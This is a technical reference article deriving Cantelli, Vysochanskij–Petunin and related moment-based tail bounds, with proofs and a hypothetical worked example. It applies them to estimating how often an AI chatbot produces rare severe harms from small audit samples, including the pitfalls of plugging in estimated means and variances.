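# Cantelli and Vysochanskij–Petunin tail bounds for estimating rare harms of AI systems from small audits

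## What an audit measures and what a tail bound promises

Cantelli's inequality and the Vysochanskij–Petunin (VP) inequality each put an upper limit on how often a quantity lands far above its average, without requiring a formula for its distribution. Cantelli's inequality requires only the mean and variance. The VP inequality gives a tighter limit but also requires the distribution to have a single peak. Statisticians have applied such bounds to factory quality control and financial losses. An auditor of AI systems might want them for much the same reason, since severe harms are rare, audits are small, and the worst cases in use are probably worse than anything in the sample.

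Take an auditor who draws 1,000 conversations at random from a chatbot's use and gives each one a harm score between 0 and 1, where higher means worse. No conversation scores above 0.5. The scores average 0.10, with a standard deviation of 0.10. How often does a conversation in use score 0.9 or more? (The audit is hypothetical, and the calculations on it are this reference's own.)

### The terms

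Harm scores come in three kinds. A yes/no score is 1 if the harm occurred and 0 if it did not. A bounded score runs along a scale with fixed ends, like the one in the example. An unbounded score, such as money lost, has no upper limit. In an illustration in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) convert test failure rates into expected losses and arrive at a yearly liability on the order of $10,000 for a medium-sized platform.

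The mean μ is the average score over all the conversations the chatbot has in use. The variance σ² is the average squared distance from that mean, and its square root, the standard deviation σ, is in the same units as the score. The auditor can only estimate these values from the sample. Suppose for now that the estimates are exact. Then a score of 0.9 lies eight standard deviations above the mean. The tail probability is the share of all conversations that score at or above a chosen severe level s, here 0.9. A clean audit is one in which no score in the sample reaches s.

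The tail probability, a property of the chatbot, is easily confused with the confidence level, a property of the auditor's procedure. The confidence level is how often the computed limit would lie at or above the true tail probability if auditors repeatedly drew fresh samples and computed a limit from each in the same way. *R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating whole AI systems, gives an example in which the confidence level stays at 95% while the limit on the failure rate falls. With 29 failure-free trials, the failure rate is bounded below 0.10; with 299, below 0.01; and with 2,995, below 0.001. The terms may be especially confusing for readers from finance, because *A one-sided Vysochanskii-Petunin inequality with financial applications* (Mercadier and Strobel, 2021) uses "confidence level" for the tail probability itself.

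According to *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026), one limitation of the standard interval for a failure rate is that it is correct only up to a confidence level the user chooses. A bound computed from the true mean and variance holds without a confidence level, but if the auditor has to estimate the mean and variance from a sample, the bound again holds only up to a confidence level.

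Two scores are independent if knowing one gives no information about the other. A thousand conversations from forty users are not a thousand independent draws, since one user who keeps pushing for the same forbidden answer will produce a run of similar scores. The inequalities below concern a single conversation picked at random, so they hold with or without independence. The usual guarantees for estimates do require it. The *R-BED* figures, for example, assume independent trials from the operating distribution, which is the mix of requests the system receives in use.

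### Markov's and Chebyshev's inequalities

Let X be a harm score that is never negative, and let s be a positive level. Markov's inequality is

P(X ≥ s) ≤ μ/s.

*Proof.* X is at least s whenever it reaches s, and at least 0 otherwise, so μ ≥ s·P(X ≥ s); divide by s.

In the example the limit is 0.10/0.9, or about 11%. This is not reassuring, but the mean alone cannot give a lower limit. If one conversation in nine scored exactly 0.9 and the rest scored 0, the mean would be 0.10 and the share scoring at least 0.9 would equal the limit. Savage (1961), in *Probability Inequalities of the Tchebycheff Type*, calls the inequality rather weak and finds this unsurprising, given how little one knows about a distribution from its mean.

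Chebyshev's inequality adds the variance. For any k > 0,

P(|X − μ| ≥ kσ) ≤ 1/k².

*Proof.* Apply Markov's inequality to (X − μ)², whose mean is σ², at the level k²σ².

With k = 8 the limit drops to 1/64, or about 1.6%. A distribution can also attain this limit, but *Sharp Inequalities of Bienaymé-Chebyshev and Gauß Type for Possibly Asymmetric Intervals* (Ion, Klaassen and van den Heuvel, 2022) shows that this happens only when every score is either at the mean or exactly k standard deviations from it. In the example audit, 63 conversations in 64 would have to score 0.10, with the rest split evenly between 0.9 and −0.7, but −0.7 is not on the scale. Chebyshev's inequality covers deviations in both directions, while the auditor is interested only in unusually harmful conversations.

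### From Gauss to the one-sided bounds

Cantelli's inequality covers only the upper side of the distribution. Under it, the probability that a score lies k or more standard deviations above its mean is at most 1/(1+k²). At k = 8 this bound is 1/65, compared with 1/64 for Chebyshev's, so an auditor concerned with extreme scores gains almost nothing by switching. Knowing that the distribution has one peak tightens the bound much more, and that idea is also the oldest in the subject.

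Gauss proved in 1823 that for a distribution with a single peak, the probability of landing k or more units away from the peak is at most 4/(9k²), where the unit is the root-mean-square distance from the peak. *The Three Sigma Rule* (Pukelsheim, 1994) dates the result to 1821. Bienaymé found the simpler bound 1/k², which does not require a single peak, in 1853 while discussing the least-squares method. Chebyshev proved it again in 1867 by a more direct argument, as part of his proof of the law of large numbers. Ion and colleagues are amazed that Gauss's sharper inequality came first.

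Cantelli, who worked as an actuary from 1903 to 1923, published his inequality in 1928. According to Regazzini (2005), in *Probability and statistics in Italy during the First World War*, he was already extending the Bienaymé–Chebyshev method during the war, in work connected with a 1910 paper.

To use Gauss's bound, one has to know where the distribution's peak is, and Ion and colleagues remark that the mean is usually easier to estimate accurately. Vysochanskij and Petunin removed the need to know the peak in 1980. *On a Gauss inequality for the unimodal distributions* (Vysočanskiĭ and Petunin, 1982), a short companion note, considers the probability that a value from a unimodal distribution lies more than k times the root-mean-square distance from any chosen point, where that distance is measured from the same point. It bounds this probability by 4/(9k²) when k is at least 2. Measured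 from the mean at k = 3, the bound is 4/81, just under 5%. Pukelsheim presents this as the proof of the "three sigma rule", by which at most 5% of values lie more than three standard deviations from the mean.

Mercadier and Strobel derived the one-sided version in 2021 for financial risk, where the concern is large losses rather than unexpected gains. For a single-peaked distribution and k² of at least 5/3, the bound is four ninths of Cantelli's, or about 0.7% in the example. Mercadier and Strobel knew of no readily available earlier version, although Henry Bottomley had given the result in 2001. In 2022, Ion and colleagues listed their own theorem with the same bound among results that seemed new.

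*The Exact Worst-Case Tail Probability under Bounded Kurtosis* (2026) adds to the mean and variance a cap on the kurtosis, the average fourth power of the distance from the mean in standard deviations. Cantelli's inequality, which uses only the mean and variance, guarantees a tail probability of 1% or less starting at 9.95 standard deviations above the mean. If the kurtosis is at most 3, the value for a normal distribution, 3.88 standard deviations are enough. But the user has to know something about fourth powers, which depend on rare extreme scores even more than the variance does.

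### Why an auditor would want a bound from moments

Means, variances and averages of higher powers are called moments. Savage recommends moment bounds when the form of the distribution is unknown, and writes that the user needs only "good estimates of certain population moments". An auditor of a new AI system usually does not know the form of the distribution, but it is less clear whether the auditor has good estimates of its moments.

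The auditor also has a reason to use a moment bound, which falls as the severe level rises. A counting bound uses only the number of sampled scores that reached the severe level. If none of 1,000 sampled conversations scored 0.6 or more, the counting bound is about 0.3% at 95% confidence, whether the severe level is 0.6, 0.9 or 0.99. By Cantelli's inequality, the limit in the example is 3.8% for scores of 0.6 or more and 1.5% for scores of 0.9 or more.

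In this audit, the moment bounds are never tighter than the counting bound. The scale ends at 1.0, nine standard deviations above the mean, and even there the VP limit is about 0.5%. With an unbounded score, Cantelli's inequality limits the probability of a loss at least 100 standard deviations above the mean to 1 in 10,001. This is about thirty times lower than the counting bound, and the auditor seems to get it from the same 1,000 conversations.

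I would be suspicious of that, were it a sales pitch, and the auditor should be too.

The two inequalities can bound the probability of harms larger than any in the sample only because they use the true mean and standard deviation, which the auditor does not know. Suppose one conversation in 100,000 costs a user a million dollars and the rest cost a few dollars at most. That rare case alone makes the true standard deviation about $3,160. An audit of 1,000 conversations has a 99% chance of missing it, and the auditor would then report a standard deviation of a few dollars. How useful the inequalities are in practice depends mostly on whether an auditor can rule out errors of this kind.

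### Most safety tests do not produce a graded score

A more mundane obstacle is that few AI safety benchmarks, which are standardised tests for harmful behaviour, distinguish levels of severity. Yu and colleagues reviewed 210 of them and found that 166 (79%) use pass/fail proportions as their main or only measure, such as the share of responses that are biased or of attacks that succeed. Only 36 distinguish levels of severity, and only 14 of those give a principled reason for the levels, such as earlier research or an industry standard. The other 22 rely on their developers' judgement or on labels from a language model, or give no reason.

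Moment bounds add nothing to pass/fail data. If a score is 1 for a failure and 0 for a pass, its mean is the failure rate, and Markov's inequality at level 1 returns that same rate. The variance follows from the mean, so it adds no information. After an audit that finds no failures, the sample mean and variance are both 0, and an auditor who put them into Cantelli's formula would wrongly conclude that failures never happen. The Vysochanskij–Petunin inequality does not apply, because it requires a distribution with a single peak and pass/fail scores have separate peaks at 0 and 1.

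So the auditor needs graded scores, and has to keep them. The benchmark AIR 2024, which Yu and colleagues examine as a case study, grades each response 0, 0.5 or 1, but its main metric is the share of responses that score 1, so a 0.5 counts the same as a 0. *SHARP* (2026) instead compares language models by the severe end of their harm scores. Tail severity was highest for bias and consistently lower for ethical misalignment, a difference that an average over all harms would hide.

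Yu and colleagues point out that on a 1-to-5 scale it is often unclear whether neighbouring levels are equal steps of harm, and that halving a toxicity score need not halve the harm that users meet. The spacing of the scale affects moment bounds because it changes the mean and variance. If we square every score in the example audit, the conversations keep their order, and those that scored 0.9 or more are exactly those that now score 0.81 or more. The mean of the squared scores is 0.10² + 0.10² = 0.02, so Markov's limit falls from 11% to 0.02/0.81, or 2.5%. Both limits are correct, but a regulator who ranked two chatbots by such limits could easily get a ranking that reflects the scales used rather than the harm.

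Perhaps for these reasons, auditors do not seem to have adopted the inequalities. Four preprint searches and one web search found no published audit of a deployed AI system that relies on Cantelli's inequality or VP, though a search that small could well have missed one. The closest use of either in AI is in training, where *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) applies Cantelli's inequality to limit how often a learning agent incurs a high cost.

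## Proofs when the mean and variance are known

If an auditor knows only the true mean μ and variance σ² of a chatbot's harm scores, and not even the range of the scale, Cantelli's inequality gives the tightest provable upper bound on the share of conversations that score far above the mean. Its proof takes a few lines and uses Markov's inequality. Almost the same proof, with a stronger inequality in place of Markov's, gives the one-sided VP bound.

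### Cantelli's inequality

Let X be the score of a conversation picked at random. Let r > 0 be the distance from the mean up to the severe level, and let k = r/σ be the same distance in standard deviations. Then

P(X ≥ μ + r) ≤ σ²/(σ² + r²) = 1/(1 + k²).

*Proof.* Let Y = X − μ, which has mean 0 and variance σ², and take any number u ≥ 0.

1. Shift: Y is at least r exactly when Y + u is at least r + u.
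2. Square: since r + u is positive, (Y + u)² is then at least (r + u)².
3. Apply Markov's inequality to (Y + u)², whose mean is σ² + u². This gives P(Y ≥ r) ≤ (σ² + u²)/(r + u)².
4. Choose the shift: the limit in step 3 holds for every u, so we can take the u that makes it smallest. Its derivative has the same sign as ur − σ², so it falls until u = σ²/r and rises afterwards. Putting u = σ²/r into step 3 gives σ²/(σ² + r²).

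With u = 0, step 3 is Chebyshev's inequality. The best shift is u = σ/k. At k = 8 this is only an eighth of a standard deviation, so Cantelli's bound of 1/65 is close to Chebyshev's 1/64. At k = 1 the shift is a full standard deviation, which halves the bound from 1 to 1/2.

The proof amounts to covering a step with a parabola. The step is 0 for scores below the severe level and 1 from there upward, so its average is the tail probability. The parabola ((Y + u)/(r + u))² never lies below the step, and its average depends only on the mean and variance. The two curves touch at just two places, Y = r and Y = −u, so the limit is exact only if every score sits at one of them:

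- μ + kσ, with probability 1/(1 + k²);
- μ − σ/k, with probability k²/(1 + k²).

Ion and colleagues show that no other distribution attains the limit. In the example audit, where the mean and standard deviation are both 0.10 and the severe level is 0.9, the distribution that attains it has one conversation in 65 scoring 0.9 and the other 64 scoring 0.0875. Both scores are on the scale, unlike the score of −0.7 that Chebyshev's worst case needed for this audit.

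Because a distribution attains the bound, no proof that uses only the mean and variance can lower it. Bertsimas and Popescu (1999), in *Optimal Inequalities in Probability Theory*, generalise the method to any set of moments by looking for the polynomial that lies on or above the step function and has the lowest average. They find it strange that modern textbooks ignore the one-sided inequality, which they trace back at least to an exercise in Uspensky's 1937 book, published nine years after Cantelli's paper.

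For harm scores, I would not give much weight to the common complaint, which *Tight tail probability bounds for distribution-free decision making* (2020) repeats for Chebyshev's inequality, that only pathological distributions attain bounds of this kind. A chatbot that gives a dull answer 64 times in 65 and a terrible one the other time is roughly what the auditor is looking for, even though a similar pattern in the length of a machine part would be odd.

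### The Vysochanskij–Petunin inequality

A distribution is unimodal if its density never falls before the mode and never rises after it. Only the mode may have a point mass. The density may be flat in places, so a uniform distribution is unimodal.

Let X be unimodal, let α be any number at all, and let ρ² be the average of (X − α)². Then

P(|X − α| ≥ r) ≤ 4ρ²/(9r²) if r ≥ √(8/3)·ρ,

P(|X − α| ≥ r) ≤ 4ρ²/(3r²) − 1/3 if r ≤ √(8/3)·ρ.

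The switch comes at about 1.63ρ, where both lines give 1/6. For r below ρ the second line exceeds 1 and is useless.

Pukelsheim correctly writes the bound as the larger of the two expressions. The formula is worth checking before it goes into code, because some published versions contain errors. Ion and colleagues print the right cases but describe the bound as the smaller of the two expressions. *One Hundred Probability and Statistics Inequalities* (2021) has 4/9 instead of 4/3 in the second line, which would make the bound on the probability −1/6 at the point where the two cases meet.

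### Where the factor 4/9 comes from

Khintchine showed in 1938 that one can produce any unimodal distribution by drawing an endpoint at random and then picking a point uniformly between the mode and that endpoint. To the right of the mode, the density never rises, so the area under it can be divided into thin horizontal slabs, each running from the mode to where the density drops below the slab's height. Each slab is a uniform distribution, so this part of the density is a mixture of uniform distributions. A point mass at the mode is a slab of zero length.

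It is therefore enough to study one uniform distribution. Suppose the distance from the mode is uniform between 0 and c. Its mean square is c²/3, and the share of it beyond r is 1 − r/c if c is larger than r, and 0 otherwise. For every c > r,

1 − r/c ≤ (4/(9r²)) · (c²/3).

*Proof.* Subtract the left side from the right and multiply by 27r²c. The result is (2c − 3r)²(c + 3r), which is never negative.

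Averaging over all the slabs gives Gauss's inequality, which bounds the probability of landing r or more away from the mode by 4τ²/(9r²), where τ² is the mean-square distance from the mode. Pukelsheim credits the idea of starting from uniform densities to Cramér's 1946 textbook. Ion and colleagues also start from Khintchine's mixture, but finish with Jensen's inequality, which shows that replacing the endpoints beyond r with their average never lowers the tail probability.

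The two sides are equal only when c = 3r/2, which explains the factor 4/9. If the distribution could have any shape, the worst case would put all the tail mass exactly at distance r, where each unit of mass adds r² to the mean square. With a single peak, the mass has to spread out from the mode, and the worst case spreads it evenly out to distance 3r/2. Each unit of mass then adds only ¾r² on average, so the same mean square allows 4/3 as much mass. Only a third of that mass lies beyond r, so the bound is 4/3 × 1/3 = 4/9 of the bound for an arbitrary shape.

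The rest of the mass is at the mode. For r below about 1.15τ there is not enough mass for this arrangement, and Gauss's bound becomes 1 − r/(√3·τ), which a uniform distribution attains.

### From the mode to any other centre

Gauss's inequality uses distance from the mode, but the auditor knows the mean. Pukelsheim moves from the mode to the mean by rearranging the density. Let the chosen centre be 0, let the mode lie to its right, and let h be the average height of the density between 0 and r.

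If the mode is near the centre, the density drops below h before it reaches r. Pukelsheim sets the density to h from 0 up to the point of the drop and moves the excess probability into a narrow spike at 0. The new density has its mode at 0 and the same probability beyond r. As the spike narrows, the mean square is in the limit no larger than before. Gauss's inequality then bounds the probability beyond r by 4ρ²/(9r²).

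If the mode is far away, the density is still at or above h when it gets to r. The mass between −r and r then leans towards r and cannot huddle around 0. Its mean square is at least r²/4, the value for a uniform distribution from −r/2 to r. Mass outside that range has a mean square of at least r². Writing P for the probability outside,

ρ² ≥ r²P + (r²/4)(1 − P),

and solving for P gives 4ρ²/(3r²) − 1/3. The auditor does not know where the mode is, so the limit has to be the larger of the two results.

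### The one-sided form

Mercadier and Strobel rerun Cantelli's argument with the VP inequality in step 3. Let Y = X − μ again, now with a unimodal distribution. For any u ≥ 0,

P(Y ≥ r) ≤ P(|Y + u| ≥ r + u).

The right side is the probability that Y lies at least r + u away from the centre −u, and the mean-square distance from that centre is σ² + u². Both branches of the VP inequality depend on u only through the ratio (σ² + u²)/(r + u)², and both rise with it. Cantelli's proof has already found the smallest value of this ratio: it is 1/(1 + k²), at u = σ²/r. Hence

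P(X ≥ μ + kσ) ≤ 4/(9(1 + k²)) if k² ≥ 5/3,

P(X ≥ μ + kσ) ≤ 4/(3(1 + k²)) − 1/3 if k² ≤ 5/3.

The VP inequality switches branches where the ratio is 3/8, which here means 1 + k² = 8/3, so k² = 5/3 and k is about 1.29. Both lines give 1/6 at that distance. One standard deviation above the mean, the second line gives 1/3, compared with Cantelli's 1/2.

The derivation requires the VP inequality for an arbitrary centre because it uses a centre slightly below the mean. If the centre were fixed at the mean, the auditor would get only the two-sided bound, which is 4/(9k²) at large distances.

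According to Zhao, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2026), in *Extremal cases of distortion risk measures with partial information*, Li had already published the equivalent result for quantiles in 2018, for tail probabilities up to 1/6. That range includes every probability an auditor of rare harms would care about.

Ion and colleagues give the distributions that attain the one-sided limit. When k² ≥ 5/3, the distribution has a point mass of (3k² − 1)/(3(1 + k²)) at μ − σ/k, the lower of Cantelli's two scores. The remaining probability, 4/(3(1 + k²)), is spread evenly from that score up to μ + σ(1 + 3k²)/(2k), and a third of it lies beyond the severe level. For smaller k, the point mass is at the severe level and the rest is spread evenly below it.

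In the example audit, about 98% of conversations would score 0.0875 and the other 2% would spread evenly between 0.0875 and 1.31. Scores can only range from 0 to 1, so this distribution is impossible, and the VP limit of 0.7% is probably a little too cautious.

### How far above the mean the severe level has to be

Both bounds can also be solved for how far above the mean the severe level must be to guarantee a tail probability of at most q. The distance is √(1/q − 1) standard deviations under Cantelli's inequality and √(4/(9q) − 1) under the one-sided VP bound, for q up to 1/6. The table compares these distances with those required under three stronger assumptions.

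| Known besides the mean and variance | Limit at 3 standard deviations | Distance for 1 in 100 | Distance for 1 in 10,000 | Distance for 1 in a million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (Cantelli) | 10% | 9.95 | 100 | 1,000 |
| One peak (one-sided VP) | 4.4% | 6.59 | 66.7 | 667 |
| One peak and symmetry | 2.5% | 4.71 | 47.1 | 471 |
| Kurtosis at most 3 | 3.0% | 3.88 | 11.9 | 37.6 |
| Normal distribution | 0.13% | 2.33 | 3.72 | 4.75 |

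The symmetric row uses a formula from Ion and colleagues, and the kurtosis row uses one from *The Exact Worst-Case Tail Probability under Bounded Kurtosis*. We calculated any values that those works do not print.

Under either Cantelli's inequality or the Vysochanskij–Petunin (VP) inequality, proving a tail probability a hundred times smaller requires the severe level to be about ten times as far from the mean. For a normal distribution, a hundredfold reduction, from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in a million, takes only about one more standard deviation. VP's assumption that the distribution has a single peak shortens Cantelli's distances by about a third, but they are still very long.

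In the example audit, Cantelli's inequality cannot guarantee a probability of at most 1 in 100 for reaching any score on the scale. VP gives that guarantee for scores of 0.76 or more. For VP to guarantee a probability of at most 1 in 10,000 for scores of 0.9 or more, with the mean still at 0.10, the standard deviation would have to be at most 0.012.

Knowing where the mode is does not help much either. Ion and colleagues give a sharper bound for distributions whose mode equals their mean, but at three standard deviations it is 4.3% instead of 4.4%.

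I think an auditor should be wary of the kurtosis row, even though it looks attractive. Cantelli's two-point distribution has a kurtosis of k² − 1 + 1/k², and *The Exact Worst-Case Tail Probability under Bounded Kurtosis* proves that, at distances beyond one standard deviation, a cap on kurtosis improves Cantelli's bound only if it is lower than that. At k = 8, the cap would have to be below about 63. A harm that either happens or does not has a kurtosis of about 1/p when its probability p is small. For a harm that happens once in a million conversations, the kurtosis is about a million, so an auditor who assumes a kurtosis of 3 has assumed that no such harm dominates the scores.

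With a cap of 3, Cantelli's advantage over Chebyshev's inequality also disappears from about 1.9 standard deviations onward. The worst-case probability of a score that far above the mean then equals the worst-case probability of a score that far from the mean in either direction.

### Yes/no harms

Let p be the true rate of a yes/no harm. The mean score is p and the variance is p(1 − p). The severe level is 1, which lies 1 − p above the mean, so

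k² = (1 − p)²/(p(1 − p)) = (1 − p)/p, and 1 + k² = 1/p.

Cantelli's limit is therefore exactly p, as expected, because a yes/no score has only two values and is always Cantelli's worst case. The limit is correct but circular, since the auditor had to know p to work out the mean and variance.

The VP bound does not apply to a yes/no score, because the theorem requires a distribution with a single peak and a yes/no score has two. If the harm occurs with probability p, the formula gives an upper bound of 4p/9 when p is at most 3/8 and (4p − 1)/3 when p is larger, and both are below p. For example, if a chatbot reveals somebody's home address in 9 conversations out of 1,000, the formula gives an upper bound of 4 in 1,000.

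Giving the two peaks some width does not rescue the formula. Suppose a grader spreads the harmless conversations evenly between 0 and 0.1, and the harmful 0.9% evenly between 0.9 and 1. The VP formula then gives a limit of 0.5% for scores of 0.9 or more. The truth is still 0.9%. (This calculation, like those on graded scores below, is this reference's own.)

A less obvious problem is that coarse grades can make the VP bound fail. Suppose a benchmark grades every response 0, 0.5 or 1, as AIR 2024 does, and 98% of responses get 0, 1% get 0.5 and 1% get 1. A bar chart of these grades has one peak, at 0, so an auditor could easily call the distribution unimodal. But the VP formula gives an upper limit of 0.56% for the share of responses graded 1, while the true share is 1%. Cantelli's limit of 1.25% holds.

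The formula fails because 0.5 and 1 also have point masses. One way to fix this is to spread each grade evenly over an interval of width h, where h is one step of the scale. This turns the bar chart into a density with one peak, adds h²/12 to the variance, and lowers the severe level by h/2. The Vysochanskij–Petunin inequality then applies.

With three grades, the repaired limit is 2.6%, worse than Cantelli's, so the auditor may as well use Cantelli's. On a scale from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01, the repair raises the limit in the example audit only from 0.68% to 0.69%. So the VP inequality is usable with fine grades, provided that the bar chart has one peak.

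### What a wrong assumption about the peak costs

Suppose the auditor has the right mean and variance but wrongly assumes that the distribution has a single peak. Cantelli's inequality still holds, because it makes no assumption about the distribution's shape. For k² of at least 5/3, Cantelli's limit is 9/4 times the VP limit, so the true tail probability can be at most 9/4 times the VP limit. The yes/no harm shows that it can be that large. For smaller k², the ratio of the two limits is 3/(3 − k²), which rises from 1 at the mean to 9/4 at k² = 5/3.

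This penalty is mild for rare-event estimation. If an auditor publishes a limit of 0.7% after wrongly assuming that the distribution is unimodal, the chatbot's true rate may be 1.5%. That error is bad enough that a regulator would want to know about it, but the published limit is still roughly the right size.

Underestimating the standard deviation can make either limit too low by any factor. Far from the mean, both limits are nearly proportional to σ², so an auditor who puts the standard deviation at two thirds of its true value makes Cantelli's limit too low by a factor of about 9/4, the largest error that wrongly assuming a single peak can cause. In the earlier example of the rare million-dollar loss, reporting a standard deviation of $3 instead of $3,160 makes the limit for very large losses too low by a factor of about a million.

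So I would spend most of an audit's effort on the variance and comparatively little on arguing about the peak.

### When Markov's inequality is better

Cantelli's inequality makes no use of the fact that harm scores are never negative. Markov's inequality does, and sometimes it gives the lower limit even though it needs only the mean. For a severe level s above the mean, Markov's limit is lower when

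μ/s < σ²/(σ² + (s − μ)²).

Multiply out, cancel the terms in μσ², and divide by s − μ. What remains is σ² > μ(s − μ).

Cantelli's worst case gives most conversations a score of μ − σ²/(s − μ). When σ² is larger than μ(s − μ), this score is negative, which is impossible for a harm score. Bertsimas and Popescu prove that the smaller of Markov's and Cantelli's limits is the best possible for a nonnegative score with a known mean and variance. When Markov's limit is smaller, a distribution can come arbitrarily close to it by placing nearly all its mass at 0 and s, and a vanishingly small share extremely far out to supply the rest of the variance.

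Equivalently, Markov's inequality gives a tighter bound than Cantelli's when the severe level is below μ + σ²/μ. This threshold is 0.2 in the example audit, and any level worth calling severe is higher, so the auditor should use Cantelli's.

The threshold can be very large when losses are measured in money. In the million-dollar example, if all the other conversations cost nothing, the mean loss is $10 and the threshold is $1 million. For losses of $100,000 or more, Markov's limit is 1 in 10,000 and Cantelli's is about 1 in 1,000, while the true probability is 1 in 100,000. For losses of $10 million or more, Cantelli's limit is lower, at about 1 in 10 million compared with Markov's 1 in a million. An auditor who knows both the mean and the variance should compute both limits and report the lower one.

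A single peak helps Markov's inequality as well. If most conversations score near 0 and the density only falls from there, Khintchine's slabs all start at 0. A slab that runs to c has mean c/2. Its share beyond s, which is 1 − s/c for c > s, is never more than c/(4s), because the difference between the two is (c − 2s)²/(4sc). Averaging over the slabs gives

P(X ≥ s) ≤ μ/(2s),

half of Markov's limit. In the example audit this is 5.6%, if the scores have that shape. It is still far above the VP limit of 0.7%, but it does not require a variance, which for money losses may be worth a lot.

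### Scores between 0 and 1

On a scale from 0 to 1, the mean also puts a ceiling on the variance:

σ² ≤ μ(1 − μ).

*Proof.* Since X is between 0 and 1, X² is at most X, so the average of X² is at most μ. Subtracting μ² from both sides shows that the variance is at most μ − μ² = μ(1 − μ).

For scores between 0 and 1 with mean μ, the Bhatia–Davis inequality bounds the variance by μ(1 − μ). The variance equals this bound only when every score is 0 or 1. If a chatbot's mean score is 0.10, the standard deviation is therefore at most 0.30.

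Putting this ceiling into Cantelli's formula gives a valid bound without knowledge of the variance, but the bound is never better than Markov's. At s = 1 both bounds equal μ. At any lower severe level, the ceiling μ(1 − μ) is larger than μ(s − μ), so Markov's inequality gives the smaller bound. An auditor therefore gains from Cantelli's inequality on this scale only by knowing that the variance is well below its ceiling.

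The same reasoning gives a quick check on the single peak. For a unimodal score between 0 and 1 with a mean of at most 1/2, the ceiling is lower:

σ² ≤ 2μ/3 − μ².

Suppose first that the mode is at 0, and let c again be the endpoint of a slab. The mean μ is half the average of c, and the average of X² is a third of the average of c². Since c² is at most c, the average of X² is at most 2μ/3. Moving the mode away from 0 only lowers this bound. With a mean of 0.10, a unimodal score therefore has a standard deviation of at most 0.24, so a true standard deviation of 0.27 would show that the scores have more than one peak. A standard deviation below 0.24 would not show that they have only one, since many distributions with two peaks have a small variance.

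The ceiling on scores also limits how much a rare failure can raise the variance. Suppose the example chatbot has an extra failure that occurs in one conversation out of 100,000 and scores the maximum of 1.0. The audit would probably miss it, but it raises the true standard deviation only from 0.10 to 0.10004, and Cantelli's bound on the probability of a score of 0.9 or more stays at about 1.5%. When the score is money lost, an equally rare failure can raise the standard deviation a thousandfold.

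## Proofs when the mean and variance are estimated from the audit

Every limit so far has used the chatbot's true mean and variance, but an auditor has only the mean and variance of the audit sample. Putting these into Cantelli's formula gives a plug-in bound that is not guaranteed to hold. Two kinds of theorem provide a guarantee: inequalities for the score of the next output, and confidence limits for the mean and standard deviation. Both give much higher limits than the plug-in bound, and after a clean audit neither gives a limit below the one from simple counting.

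### How the plug-in bound fails

Suppose a conversation scores 1 if it contains a particular harm and 0 otherwise, and the harm happens in one conversation in 1,000. The chance that 1,000 independent conversations contain no harm is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or 37%. If that happens, the sample mean and sample variance are both 0, and putting them into Cantelli's formula gives an upper bound of 0/(0 + 1²) = 0 on the probability of a score of 1, although the true probability is 0.001.

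The remaining audits do not do much better. For a yes/no score, Cantelli's limit equals whatever rate goes into it, so the plug-in bound is just the share of harmful conversations in the sample. (This is exact if the auditor divides by n when computing the variance.) An audit with one harm gives 0.1% and an audit with two gives 0.2%. These are reasonable estimates, but an upper limit should usually lie above the truth. If the true rate is 0.15%, every audit with no harm or one harm reports too low a figure, and that is 56% of audits. (Calculations in this section are this reference's own unless a source is named.)

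A larger audit fixes the problem for this harm but not for a rarer one. Whatever the sample size n, a harm that happens on average once in n conversations is missing from about 37% of audits of that size.

In *Chance Constrained Stochastic Optimal Control Based on Sample Statistics*, Priore and Oishi (2023) make the same complaint about control engineering, where designers often treat sample moments as the true moments. They point out that, with a finite sample, this gives no assurance that the system meets its safety requirement.

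### A limit for the next output

In 1984 Saw, Yang and Mo proved a version of Chebyshev's inequality that uses only sample moments. Let m be the mean of the n audited scores and σ̂ their standard deviation, computed with the usual divisor n − 1. Let Xₙ₊₁ be the score of one further conversation, and let λ be a number of sample standard deviations that the auditor fixes in advance. In the form that Stellato, Van Parys and Goulart (2017), in *Multivariate Chebyshev Inequality with Estimated Mean and Variance*, give it, the inequality is

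P(|Xₙ₊₁ − m| ≥ λσ̂) ≤ (1/(n+1)) · ⌊(n+1)(n² − 1 + nλ²)/(n²λ²)⌋,

where the brackets ⌊ ⌋ mean rounding down to a whole number. As n grows, the right side approaches Chebyshev's 1/λ².

The proof assumes that the scores are exchangeable, which means that reordering them does not change their joint probabilities. Independent draws from the same chatbot are exchangeable.

1. Put the n audited scores and the new one into a single list of n + 1 numbers, and compute the mean and standard deviation of the whole list, this time with divisor n + 1.
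2. Chebyshev's inequality holds for any list of numbers, as plain arithmetic. At most (n+1)/κ² of them can lie κ or more of the list's standard deviations from the list's mean. Since this is a count, round it down.
3. By exchangeability, the new score is equally likely to be any of the n + 1 numbers. Its chance of being one of the outlying ones is therefore at most ⌊(n+1)/κ²⌋/(n+1).
4. The list's mean and standard deviation include the new score, which the auditor has not seen. A little algebra shows that a score λσ̂ from the audit's mean is κ standard deviations from the list's mean, with κ² = n²λ²/(n² − 1 + nλ²). Putting this into step 3 gives the inequality.

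The proof never uses the true mean or variance, so the result holds even if the true variance is infinite. The proof also doesn't require independence, so an auditor who draws conversations at random from last month's log, without replacement, can apply the inequality to one more random draw from that log. The inequality does not cover a conversation held after the developer has updated the model.

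Kabán (2012), in *Non-parametric detection of meaningless distances in high dimensional data*, has a simpler version. If we measure the distance as c·√((n+1)/n) sample standard deviations, the limit becomes

(1/(n+1)) · ⌊((n+1)/n) · ((n−1)/c² + 1)⌋.

Substituting λ² = c²(n+1)/n into the first formula gives this bound, so the two bounds are the same after a change of units. At n = 1,000, λ and c differ by only 0.05%.

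Stellato and colleagues extend the result to several scores at once. If the auditor grades each conversation for d harms, the distance accounts for how the grades vary together, and the quantity inside the rounding brackets is d times as large. The extension requires an invertible sample covariance matrix, so it can't be used if any one harm scores 0 in every audited conversation.

An auditor cares only about unusually harmful outputs, and the same proof works with Cantelli's inequality in step 2. The result is neater if σ̂ has divisor n:

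P(Xₙ₊₁ ≥ m + λσ̂) ≤ (1 + ⌊n/(1+λ²)⌋)/(n+1).

*Proof.* With this divisor, κ² = nλ²/(n + 1 + λ²). At most (n + 1)/(1 + κ²) = 1 + n/(1 + λ²) numbers in the list lie κ or more standard deviations above its mean. Rounding 1 + n/(1 + λ²) down and dividing by n + 1 gives the bound.

If all the audited scores are equal, then σ̂ is 0 and the level m + λσ̂ equals m, which an ordinary harmless output will reach. In this exceptional case, the inequality covers only scores strictly above m.

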